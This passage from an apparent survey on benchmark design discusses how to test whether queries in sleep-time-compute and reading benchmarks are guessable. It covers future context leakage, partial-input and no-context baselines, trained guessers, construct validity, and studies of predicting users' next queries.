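A context can also reveal a query because part of the context is newer than the query. In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in code-completion benchmarks and call it future context leakage. Their system resembles sleep-time compute. It reads a project's files before a developer starts work, predicts which functions the developer might add, and stores notes for a smaller model that later completes the code.

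A typical benchmark of this kind takes a finished project, removes one function and has a model write it again. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the missing function is called "save". Its definition is deleted, but another file still imports it and calls it with the result of a calculation. This file reveals the function's name, what it takes as input and roughly what it does. A developer who hadn't written the function yet would have no such file.

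Deleting only the lines that call the function would leave clues behind, such as the example's comment about saving to disk and the command that prints "saved". Ma and colleagues therefore had an AI agent remove everything connected with the missing function from each project, while keeping the rest of the code working. They did this for REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 popular open-source projects.

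They then compared their system's results on the cleaned projects with its results when it could read the leftover files:

| Model completing the code | Leftover files removed | Leftover files available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0% | 34.3% |

The percentages are the shares of functions that passed their tests on the first attempt. The larger model gained twice as much from the leftover files as the smaller one, and the two scored almost the same with only the cleaned projects. A benchmark with leakage would therefore have exaggerated the difference between them. The leftover files may not account for all of the gain, because the system did its reading later in the leaky condition. If it could see the description of the missing function by then, as the competing methods could, some of the gain would come from knowing the query.

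Ma and colleagues also tested a version of the system that only forecasts functions and retrieves nothing from other files. On the cleaned projects, its forecasts raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 16.2% to 22.4%, which suggests that developers' next functions are partly predictable. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the forecasts, and it may well have been trained on these popular projects, including the missing functions. Cleaning the files doesn't fix that, and neither would counting how many forecasts match the missing function, because a memorized function would match too. A safer test would use functions that developers added after the forecasting model's training ended, together with the project as it stood just before. Ma and colleagues didn't have such a benchmark, and they acknowledge that their cleaned projects are synthetic and may differ from real ones.

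SWE-Features, Lin and colleagues' code dataset, has the same weakness in at least one item, where the agent prepared for a pull request by studying a later one. The diagram code they removed from the AIME problems would have leaked answers rather than queries.

Their word problems contain a subtler trace. People who write word problems usually choose the question first and then include the facts needed to answer it. The AIME lottery problem gives the probability as *m*/*n* in lowest terms only because the last sentence asks for *m* + *n*. Yusuf's 12-month harvest cycle is a milder example, since it matters only if the question is about a period of time. When Lin and colleagues split such problems into context and query, the context still contained facts chosen for the query. Documents and codebases that exist before anyone has a question aren't shaped by it in this way, so their queries may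 be harder to predict.

An evaluator could estimate the size of this effect by adding a few irrelevant facts to each context, such as the price of Yusuf's grapes or the colour of the juggler's shoes, while keeping the real queries and their answers the same. If the guesser then predicted far fewer of the queries, it had probably been relying on the convention that a word problem includes only facts needed to solve it.

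## What does a failed guess leave untested?

A guesser's failure shows only that one model, usually with one prompt, could not exploit one part of the input. It also gives evaluators much less to examine than a success, where they can ask how the guesser did it. Evaluators still tend to treat failure as good news about the benchmark, and Feng and colleagues object to this. One of their examples is Kaushik and Lipton's praise of SQuAD, which rests on a passage-only model's poor score. To show how wrong such a conclusion could be, Feng and colleagues built two datasets on which partial-input baselines fail, although a model with the full input can solve them without understanding the text.

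### Patterns that need both halves of the input

Both datasets are altered versions of SNLI, where a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For the first, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then appears with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model gets the same input for all three copies, so it can't label more than a third of the pairs correctly. A model that also gets the premise can copy it and label every pair correctly.

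A premise-only model would expose this trick immediately. In the second dataset, neither half reveals the label. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and only the combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
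| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, someone who knows only the code word in the premise, or only the one in the hypothesis, still has three equally likely labels to choose from. Each code word alone therefore carries zero bits of information about the label, while the two together carry all log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

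In the most extreme version, the nine pairs of code words make up the whole dataset. No hypothesis-only or premise-only model, however capable, can beat chance on it, but a nine-entry lookup table solves it perfectly.

Feng and colleagues also looked for a milder case in the original SNLI, since nobody would build a real benchmark like this. Their BERT model labelled 88.3% of the pairs correctly with the full input and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding one word to the hypothesis, the last noun of the premise, raised accuracy to 74.6%. This 4.5-point gain amounts to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had failed, which researchers often call "hard".

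One of these items pairs a premise about a boy smiling at the camera with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when it was also given the word "camera". Feng and colleagues looked up the training items that the model represented most similarly and found hypotheses about crying children paired with premises that end in "camera", all labeled "contradiction". One of those premises describes a girl showing a small child her camera, and nobody in it smiles.

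These figures are limited evidence. They date from 2019, and they show that one extra word was enough for a model trained to use it, but not that the full-input model relied on that word. Some of the gain may also be sensible inference. In another example, the extra word is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person might also find that hypothesis a little more likely after hearing "train". The code words make the logical point without these complications.

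An evaluator can't fix the problem by running more baselines of the same kind. Feng and colleagues describe each baseline as a test of one guess about which shortcut a model might use, and nobody can list every such guess. Their example is SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, which used wrong answers selected to fool a collection of partial-input and other simple models. BERT then solved it easily with the full input. BERT may not have used a shortcut, but the selection had only guaranteed that the test was too hard for the simple models.

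### A query that gives away its answer

The same gap exists between a context and a query. Suppose a context describes a baker who makes 180 rolls, sells a third before nine o'clock, and half of the rest before noon. The query is "A school then orders 35 of her 60 remaining rolls. How many does she have left?"

A guesser has almost no chance with this item. It might guess a question about how many rolls are left at noon and answer 60, but it couldn't predict the school or the number 35. But the real query includes the fact that 60 rolls remain, so anyone who reads it can subtract 35 and answer 25 without the context. A benchmark full of such items would get a reassuringly low context-only score even though it tested only subtraction.

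It would also give misleading results about sleep-time compute. Models with and without notes would both need only a single subtraction, so preparation would appear useless even if the notes were excellent. Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic contains at least one such query, which mentions "the 49 bouncy balls", a number the model was supposed to work out from the context.

A no-context baseline would catch the baker's query, but it would miss a shortcut that, like the code words, needs both the context and the query. Suppose the context is "A theatre has 300 seats in 12 rows, and the seats in the front 4 rows are red," and the query is "How many seats can people use if 45 are broken?" Both the guesser and a model with only the query fail, because each is missing one of the two numbers needed. With the full input, a model can get the right answer, 255, by subtracting the number in the query from the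 largest number in the context, whatever the story is about.

If most items in a benchmark followed this pattern, the benchmark would pass both checks and still barely test preparation. An evaluator could look for the pattern with the method Feng and colleagues used on SNLI, giving a model only the query and the largest number in the context. If accuracy came close to the full-input score, the rest of the context would hardly matter. But the evaluator would have to suspect this pattern first, and the test would miss a benchmark where the useful number was always the last one.

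### Weak guessers

Any model that sees only half of the input will fail on the code words, but in most benchmarks, a stronger model or a better prompt will find something that a weaker one missed. Even on SNLI, the hypothesis-only score depended on the model. Gururangan and colleagues reported 67.0% with a simpler model, three points less than with BERT.

The range is much wider among current models. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Without the passages, Qwen3-8B answered 47% correctly and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model in the study, answered 67%. An evaluator who had tested only Qwen3-8B would have underestimated by 20 points how well a model can score without the passages. Some of Gemini's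 lead may come from having memorized the questions, since RACE dates from 2017.

A more capable model isn't always a better guesser. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53% without the passages and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 48%, although Gemini did better when both had the passages. An evaluator who can afford it should try several models as guessers, not just the top-ranked one.

Apart from sampling error, any guesser's score is a lower bound on how predictable the queries are. Newer models might predict more of the queries than the four guessers Lin and colleagues tested, so the conclusion that the queries are "not trivially predictable" could become outdated even if the datasets don't change.

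Filters that use baselines to remove bad items have the same weakness. Eltahir and colleagues screened QuALITY, a test with questions about long articles, by asking three models to answer without the article. They dropped every question that at least two models got right. This removed 49.7% of the 3,972 questions, compared with an expected 15.6% if the models had guessed at random. Qwen3-8B, which was not used in the screening, still answered 33% of the remaining questions correctly without the article, 8 points above chance.

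Training is another way to strengthen a baseline. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that designers do this before releasing a benchmark. They divide the questions into five groups, train a small language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been the test once. Despite the deliberately provocative title, in each round the model is tested only on questions it didn't train on. The benchmarks are about images and videos, but the model is given only text.

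They compared the scores of Qwen2-7B before and after this training:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains use template-generated questions, which contain regularities that a model can learn. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Many questions in CV-Bench ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

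An untrained baseline can miss these regularities completely. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, which was built from questions selected because they need the image. Both scores are near the 25% expected from random choice on MMStar. From these scores alone, an evaluator would have concluded that the two benchmarks were about equally sound. After training, the score rose by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and by 5.4 on MMStar.

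A trained model can also miss questions that are guessable. Training did not improve Qwen2-7B's score on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images or any such training. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Qwen2-7B's is its average probability for the correct option and GPT-4o's is the share it got right. Still, they suggest that a larger model uses knowledge from its original training, while a small trained model learns quirks of the benchmark, so an evaluator needs both models to detect both kinds of guessing. Brown and colleagues call their own score a lower bound and cite Feng and colleagues for the patterns that no such baseline can detect.

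Learnable patterns matter even if nobody trains on the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with the templates of VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding did not require seeing the videos. When they used hand-written rules to remove the most exploitable 54% of the questions, the trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, so the pruned test was harder to guess but still had shortcuts.

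An evaluator could adapt the procedure to a context-only baseline by training the guesser on contexts paired with their real queries, then testing it on contexts it hasn't seen. Stateful AIME is too small to supply the training data, but the guesser could train on earlier years' exams and would soon learn how often a problem ends with a request for *m* + *n*. Brown and colleagues point out that separate training data reveals question writers' habits but can miss patterns specific to one test. The evaluator could instead put ten contexts and their real queries in the guesser's prompt, which takes less work than training.

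Training a guesser slightly changes what it measures. Lin and colleagues presumably mean that their queries are "not trivially predictable" to a model that is new to the benchmark. But a real assistant can learn from its users' earlier queries, so the trained guesser may be the fairer comparison for practical purposes.

### Taking away the context instead

Queries like the baker's are a reason to run a no-context baseline alongside the guesser. Lin and colleagues don't list one among their baselines.

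CL-bench has one of the clearest results of this kind. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed its 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks to test whether models can learn new material from a context and apply it. Experts wrote the contexts to contain knowledge that models would not already have, such as the legal system of an invented country, altered versions of real facts, or documentation for obscure products. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks with their contexts and 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks without them.

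This is good evidence that the tasks need their contexts, but the strict marking makes it look stronger than it is. Dou and colleagues count a task as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a checklist, and the average checklist has 16.6 requirements. If all requirements were equally hard and independent, a model that met 75% of them would solve only about 0.8% of the tasks, while one that met 92% would solve about 25%. Real requirements are not independent, and GPT-5.1 may have met far fewer than 75% without the contexts. The share of individual requirements it met, with and without the context, would show how much of the work it could do from general knowledge.

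RACE does much worse on this check. In the study by Eltahir and colleagues, average accuracy over the eleven models fell from about 91% with the passages to about 52% without them. They report this as a 43% loss of accuracy, which understates how much the passages matter because a model that picks options at random would still score 25%. The models scored 66 points above chance with the passages and 27 points above it without them, so they lost about 59% of their advantage over chance. Even so, a correct answer on RACE doesn't necessarily show that the model understood the passage.

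A no-context score is hard to interpret by itself. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the context. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the context helps the first far more. Xia also adds a condition in which the model gets only the passages that it needs for the answer, and calls this oracle evidence. The share of the possible benefit that a system gets from its context is then:

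(S_context − S_none) / (S_oracle − S_none)

Two systems may each gain 0.30 from the context when the oracle evidence would have produced a gain of 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other. The first has then achieved 75% of its available gain and the second 37.5%.

For sleep-time compute, an evaluator could replace S_context with the score a model gets using prepared notes. An evaluator could also use the formula to detect a benchmark of queries like the baker's, because a model would score as well without the context as with the oracle evidence. The denominator would then be zero, and Xia treats the ratio as invalid in that case. However, the score with Xia's oracle evidence is not always an upper limit, since the selected passages may leave out a neighbouring sentence that would have helped.

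Even a benchmark that has been through a no-context filter can contain queries that don't need their context. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) builds a search test from Danish and Polish legal documents. In one example, a passage entitles the police to reimbursement of their costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", and only paragraph 4(1) explains that these are cases where an officer fails to complete training through their own fault. A query about such an officer should therefore be hard to match to the first passage without paragraph 4(1).

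A search system can fail on a query because the query is vague or because its label points to the wrong passage, and a filter based only on failure can't distinguish these cases from a real need for context. Jalocha and Michelsen filtered queries written by a language model, first with a baseline that had no access to the linked passages and then with a prompt that asked a model to check their quality. When they read a random sample of the surviving queries, only about 80% both pointed to the intended passage and needed the context.

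### Faults that survive both checks

If someone shuffled a benchmark's answer key so that each item had the answer to a different one, the guesser and the no-context baseline would both score close to the guessing floor. The benchmark would pass both checks, even though its scores would be meaningless.

A full-input test would reveal a completely shuffled answer key, because even the best models would fail. Smaller errors are harder to notice. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores about 90%, and the benchmark just looks a little difficult. The errors also lower the guesser's score, so the queries seem less predictable than they are. This is a practical concern for Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic, where o3-mini wrote both the new questions and their answers.

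Attempts to make a test harder to guess can introduce errors of this sort. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model to MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which lowered models' scores. *BenchMarker*, which checks items against 19 rules that educators use when writing exams, found that some of the new options were implausible and that some questions now had more than one correct answer. Removing the items that broke these rules changed the ranking of models more than removing items at random. Some of the rules are mostly about style, such as avoiding "none of the above", so an item can break several and still have a clear correct answer. Neither a guesser nor a no-context baseline would find any of these faults.

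All of this is part of construct validity, which is a broader concern. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with a team of 29 experts to review how 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences deal with it. Partial-input baselines help mainly with one of the paper's eight recommendations, which is to measure the intended ability and nothing else. They help somewhat with another, preparing for contamination. The other six concern how benchmark makers define the ability, choose and reuse items, compare models statistically, study errors, and justify their claims.

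The review found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and only 53.4% with any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often had to make judgement calls. When two people separately reviewed a sample of 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

Partial-input baselines can't fully test whether a benchmark follows the recommendation to measure only the intended ability. Bean and colleagues warn that strict format requirements can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to that ability, and 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed asked for structured output. In CL-bench, GPT-5.1's answers had format errors in 35.3% of the tasks it failed with the context, often alongside other mistakes. The no-context result shows that the tasks need their contexts, but the score still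 depends on both learning from the context and following format instructions.

Both checks also miss unrepresentative items, because they use the same items as the benchmark. Of the benchmarks in the review, 12.3% consist entirely of items taken from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% consist partly of such items. Bean and colleagues use AIME as an example. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's results may not carry over to larger numbers.

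This matters for Stateful AIME, which reuses those numbers. A model that prepares accurate notes on contest problems might make many more mistakes with a company's accounts, where nobody has chosen the figures for convenience. Lin and colleagues went further than most by including SWE-Features, which uses real changes to software. Only 31.2% of the benchmarks in the review came with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

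The ability being tested may also be poorly defined. Of the benchmarks that came with a definition of what they measured, 47.8% used one that experts dispute. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based, as a worked example. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. The GSM8K paper also describes it as a way to study informal reasoning, but Bean and colleagues find that broader interpretation less clear because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

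A model that scores well on Stateful GSM-Symbolic with sleep-time compute may be good at drawing conclusions from a context, predicting queries, or finding the right line in its notes. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of an ability separately. Recording a guesser's predicted queries would measure query prediction. To measure how well a model draws conclusions, an evaluator could check its notes for mistakes and omissions before any query arrives. To measure how well models find the right line, the evaluator could give them all the same correct notes and compare their answers.

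## Does a guessable query make a benchmark invalid?

A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that a model can answer many items without the missing part of the input, but not that a model given the whole input ignores that part. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models given the whole input ignore the context in natural language inference (NLI), the kind of task in SNLI. They compare the models to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. Someone who never sees the context has to cheat, but someone who sees all of it may still learn to do the task properly.

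RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, labelled 70% of SNLI test pairs correctly when trained on only the hypotheses, and 91% when trained on both sentences. The same comparison was run on δ-SNLI, where a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. RoBERTa scored 65% with the further sentence alone and 82% with the full input.

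Srikanth and Rudinger then rewrote the context of items that simple baselines had solved, changing the correct label by hand while keeping the sentence that the partial-input model sees. One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still choose "contradiction", which is now wrong.

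The full-input model labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items correctly. Its accuracy depended on which label the edit replaced:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

It also got about 75% of the 300 edited δ-SNLI items right, so it was clearly using the context. A model that only looks at which words and short phrases occur got 16% and 24%, which suggests that the new labels don't follow from simple word cues. But those scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the items. They picked many because this model had originally got them right, so if it gave the same answer after the edit, it was wrong.

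Srikanth and Rudinger call high partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs". Such a score is a reason to suspect that models ignore the context, but a further test is needed to find out whether they do. The suspicion was partly justified even here, since the model got only 21 of the 50 items right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger also acknowledge that using the context is necessary for reasoning about it but not sufficient.

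Whether a shortcut matters can depend on how the model is run. In a study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues found that when GPT-5 Mini and two other models answered without reasoning, they scored about as well on SuperGPQA from the answer choices alone as they did with the question as well. When the models reasoned first, having the question made a noticeably larger difference.

The guessers' apparent success on AIME shows that a system could get some answers from a stored guess, but not that the system with notes did. To test whether it did, the corresponding experiment for a context-only baseline would keep the context and change the query. For example, the query about Yusuf's grapes could be about five years instead of two. The answer would then be 6,525, and a system that relied on a stored answer would get it wrong.

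### The purpose of the benchmark

Whether guessable queries are a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. A reading test samples the questions someone could ask about a passage to estimate how much the reader understood. Predictable questions inflate that estimate because they let the reader skip the parts that are unlikely to come up. If four in five questions are about the main character, a reader who follows only that character can score 80% and appear to understand most of the text.

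In a test of reasoning, the effect of a guessable query depends on when the model gets the query. Expecting an AIME problem to end with "Find *m* + *n*" doesn't make it easier if the model still has to solve it from the beginning. The predictable ending matters only if the model can prepare before it gets the query, because it may then have already stored the final answer.

An assistant that prepares for its user's questions, however, is supposed to predict them. If someone asks every morning when their first meeting is, the assistant should have the answer ready. A benchmark that removed this question because a model could guess it would leave out some of the assistant's most useful work. Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that a system can anticipate the general pattern of its queries, and they compare their method to prefetching, in which an operating system loads data before a program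 requests it. They also suggest that future systems should identify which contexts have predictable questions and use this to divide computation between preparation and answering. Testing whether a system can do this requires a benchmark with some predictable queries.

A benchmark for a system that prepares before the query arrives can still have too many predictable queries, because they raise the average gain from preparation. Suppose preparation saves 10 seconds on a predictable query and 2 seconds on any other. If a fifth of real queries are predictable, users save 3.6 seconds on average. A benchmark with 70% predictable queries would show an average saving of 7.6 seconds, and one with none would show 2 seconds. Reporting the two gains separately would solve this, because readers could then calculate the average for their own users. The study of sleep-time compute found larger gains on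 more predictable queries, so its averages also depend on how many of its queries are predictable.

### How well models predict real users

Chat logs provide the most direct evidence of how predictable users are. In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for predicting a user's next query. For the public part, they began with 3.2 million conversations from the WildChat collection and 130,000 from ShareChat. The user's last message was the query to predict, and everything before it was the context. Simple filtering rules, such as keeping only English, left 148,000 conversations from WildChat and 30,500 from ShareChat.

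A language model then judged whether someone could infer the main content of each final query from the conversation. It rejected about 80% of the queries in each collection, typically because the topic changed abruptly or the query depended on information only the user knew. A second model rejected about a quarter of the rest, which left roughly one conversation in seven.

The 80% probably includes some predictable queries, because the model also rejected conversations for being unsafe, unclear or repetitive. However, the judges could see the real query, and a query often looks foreseeable once you know it. Three people reviewed 400 of the decisions and agreed with 92% of them, but they could also see the query.

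Even the queries that passed this selection were hard to guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro made three guesses for each conversation in the WildChat test set, and three models graded them on a five-point scale. In 38% of conversations, the best guess had the same intent as the real query. In another 25%, it was a different question on the right topic. One in seven of the final queries in the cleaned logs passed the selection, so if the model guessed 38% of those and none of the rest, it would guess about 5% overall. This is a rough lower estimate, since the model would surely guess some of the rejected queries too.

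Extra guesses barely raised the average grade, from 49.2 out of 100 with one guess to 50.7 with three and 50.9 with five. The queries that the model missed were mostly not its second or third choice, although guesses written in one response may also be too similar to each other. Training helped more. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, guessed the right intent in 25% of conversations before training and 34% after.

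Some of what determines the next query isn't in the conversation. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with language models about tasks of their own choice. The participants noted privately why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then predicted the participants' next messages, and a model scored how close each prediction was in meaning to the actual message. The average score was 21.6 out of 100 when the models saw only the conversation, and 30.6 when they could also read the private notes.

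The general direction of a conversation is easier to predict. Jin and colleagues found that 57% of users' messages extended or built on the previous task and 12.5% started an unrelated one. A quarter were opening messages, and excluding those, about 76% continued an existing task. Users had ten minutes per task, so people using a chatbot on their own may change subject more often.

Information about the user can also make a query easier to guess. In *Can We Predict the Next Question?*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that combines a user's profile and earlier questions with questions from similar users. On LexRAG, a set of conversations about legal problems, a model judging the predictions gave this system 0.45 and three general-purpose models between 0.24 and 0.27. The gain was smaller on CrossWOZ, a set of conversations about travel, where the system scored 0.26 and the best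 of those models scored 0.22.

Their results also suggest that counting query matches automatically can be misleading. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning, was about 0.8 for the general-purpose models' predictions on LexRAG, even though the judge rated them poorly. Two legal questions can have similar wording and subject matter and still ask for different things.

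These figures are not directly comparable with the guesser's scores on the split mathematics problems, for which nobody has published a match rate. Still, o1 and o3-mini apparently got more than a fifth of the 2024 AIME answers right with one guess each, and they needed the exact number. Unless they remembered the problems, the endings of contest problems must be much easier to predict than messages in open-ended chat. This is plausible because people who write word problems choose the facts to suit the question, while a chatbot user is reacting to a reply and may want almost anything next. The queries in Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic don't show how predictable people are either, because a model wrote them. Users with routine tasks, such as checking the same monthly report, may be much more predictable than the people in these logs.

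### Guessing one query or preparing for many

A system can prepare for a query without predicting it exactly, because one document can answer many questions on its topic. For example, *VoiceAgentRAG* (2026) describes a voice assistant in which a background agent predicts where the conversation is going and fetches documents in advance. In ten test scenarios of 20 turns each, the assistant found what it needed among these documents in 150 of the 200 turns, with rates from 45% to 95% per scenario. The paper attributes the high rates to conversations that stay on one topic, but there are exceptions. A broad comparison of product features had the highest rate, and a conversation entirely about security reached only 70%. The scenarios don't show how real customers talk.

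Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, a position paper from the company Trooly.AI, distinguishes three kinds of advance work, which can overlap:

- Grounded work depends only on what has already arrived. For the juggler, this includes working out that 60 of the 240 balls are tennis balls.
- Robust preparation is useful for many possible queries, like a table with the number of marked and unmarked balls of every sort.
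- Speculation is useful only if a guess about the future is correct, like storing "34" as the answer to the expected question.

The notes in the study by Lin and colleagues can contain all of these, because their prompts asked for both conclusions and predictions. Zhang recommends tracking each kind separately, even within one note.

He compares the strategies in an invented example. Four blocks of text arrive one second apart, starting at zero. The text ends at four seconds, when the question arrives, and the answer is due half a second later. A system that knows the question can count what it needs in 0.25 seconds per block. A system that doesn't know the question can build a general index, which takes 0.75 seconds per block but supports every question in the example. It can also guess the question, count for that guess, and start again if the guess was wrong.

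| Strategy | Answer ready after | Total processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the question, then count | 5.25 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| Build a general index | 4.25 seconds | 3.25 seconds |
| Guess the question correctly | 4.50 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| Guess the question wrongly | 5.50 seconds | 2.75 seconds |

With a limit of 3.5 seconds of processing time, a system that guesses correctly 60% of the time is right and on time in 60% of cases, while the general index is right and on time in all of them. With a limit of 2.75 seconds, the index takes too long, and guessing is the only strategy in the table that can still meet the deadline. Guessing also takes less processing time, at 2.15 seconds on average.

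The example favours the index by assuming that it covers every possible question without errors, which real notes can't do. Sofia's seven sorts of toy alone allow 120 different sums, and a query may add a fact that nobody could have indexed. For a long document, a system may have to choose which parts to work on, and that choice requires some prediction.

Systems can also prepare for several outcomes without trying to cover all of them. In *IdleSpec*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 44.7% on GAIA when it planned only for a useful tool result, 44.0% when it planned only for a failure, and 48.2% when it planned for both. Results also depend on how much an agent relies on its preparation. On 50 questions from FRAMES, Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.3% when it could treat the plans as suggestions, but 57.3%, the same as with no preparation, when it had to follow them.

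Work that involves no prediction isn't necessarily more useful. In the same study, agents that spent the wait summarising what had happened so far did not improve consistently on GAIA, while agents that planned for possible results matched or beat the unprepared agent at every difficulty level. The agents already had access to their own history, so a summary may have given them little new information.

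### Measuring what anticipation adds

Zhang proposes testing whether a prepared system benefits from its predictions by comparing it with a non-predictive control, a second system that does grounded work and robust preparation but makes no guesses about the future. If the predictive system does no better than the control, its predictions add nothing. Zhang reports no measurements for this proposal, but *Anticipate and Learn* used a similar control.

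For sleep-time compute, an evaluator could run the note-taking step twice with the same model and token budget. The first prompt would ask the model to work out everything that follows from the context without guessing the query. The second would ask for the same inferences, plus likely queries and their answers. Both conditions would need the same instructions for using the notes, because the original instructions tell the model to look for stored questions and answers.

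It is hard to fully prevent a model from predicting the query. If it adds up the juggler's marked balls because the total seems useful, it has more or less predicted the query without writing it down. Zhang also warns that when the two systems differ in their prompts or in the kind of notes they write, the comparison measures the effect of the whole predictive method, not just of its guesses.

The evaluator should also record which queries the predictive system guessed and calculate the gains separately for guessed and unguessed queries. The study of answer choices by Balepur and colleagues is a partial precedent. It grouped items by whether the answer was correct, then compared how often the inferred question matched the original in each group. To measure gains, an evaluator has to group items by whether the guess matched, then check how often the answers in each group were correct. The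 guesses should come from the system's own notes, because a separate guesser might predict different queries.

Here is an invented result, with the same items in each column:

| | Query guessed (30% of items) | Query not guessed (70% of items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| Notes without predictions | 65% | 42% | 48.9% |
| Notes with predictions | 80% | 40% | 52% |

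The notes with predictions raise accuracy by 19 points overall, by 40 points on the guessed queries and by 10 on the others. The guessed queries contribute 12 of the 19 points, but not all 12 come from predicting the query. Notes without predictions already produce 25 of the 40 points on those same queries, perhaps because queries that are easy to guess also tend to need little further work. Predicting the query adds 15 points where the guess is right and lowers accuracy by 2 points where it is wrong, which gives a net gain of 3.1 points overall. If the notes without predictions had scored 34% overall, predicting the query would have accounted for 18 of the 19 points.

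Wrong guesses can do harm because a system may keep relying on them after they have been contradicted. Zhang gives the example of an automated interviewer whose interviewee uses a chatbot for customer reports. The interviewer guesses that organising the raw data is the difficult part, but the interviewee says that the data is already organised and that the chatbot only adjusts the tone. The interviewer would still be relying on its wrong guess if it then asked how much time the chatbot saved on cleaning the data.

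An evaluator can also test for the effect of guesses by deleting the predicted queries and their answers from finished notes and running the test again. This leaves the rest of the notes unchanged, but it may underestimate the effect. Zhang points out that deleting an assumption doesn't always remove its influence, since the model may have used it to decide what else to calculate.

The separate gains also show whether predictions would be worthwhile for other users. In the invented result, predictions raise average accuracy only if the system guesses more than about 12% of the queries. Suppose it guessed 5%, the rough lower estimate for the chat logs, and the gains in each column stayed the same. Predictions would then lower accuracy by about 1 point, while notes without predictions would raise it by almost 13.
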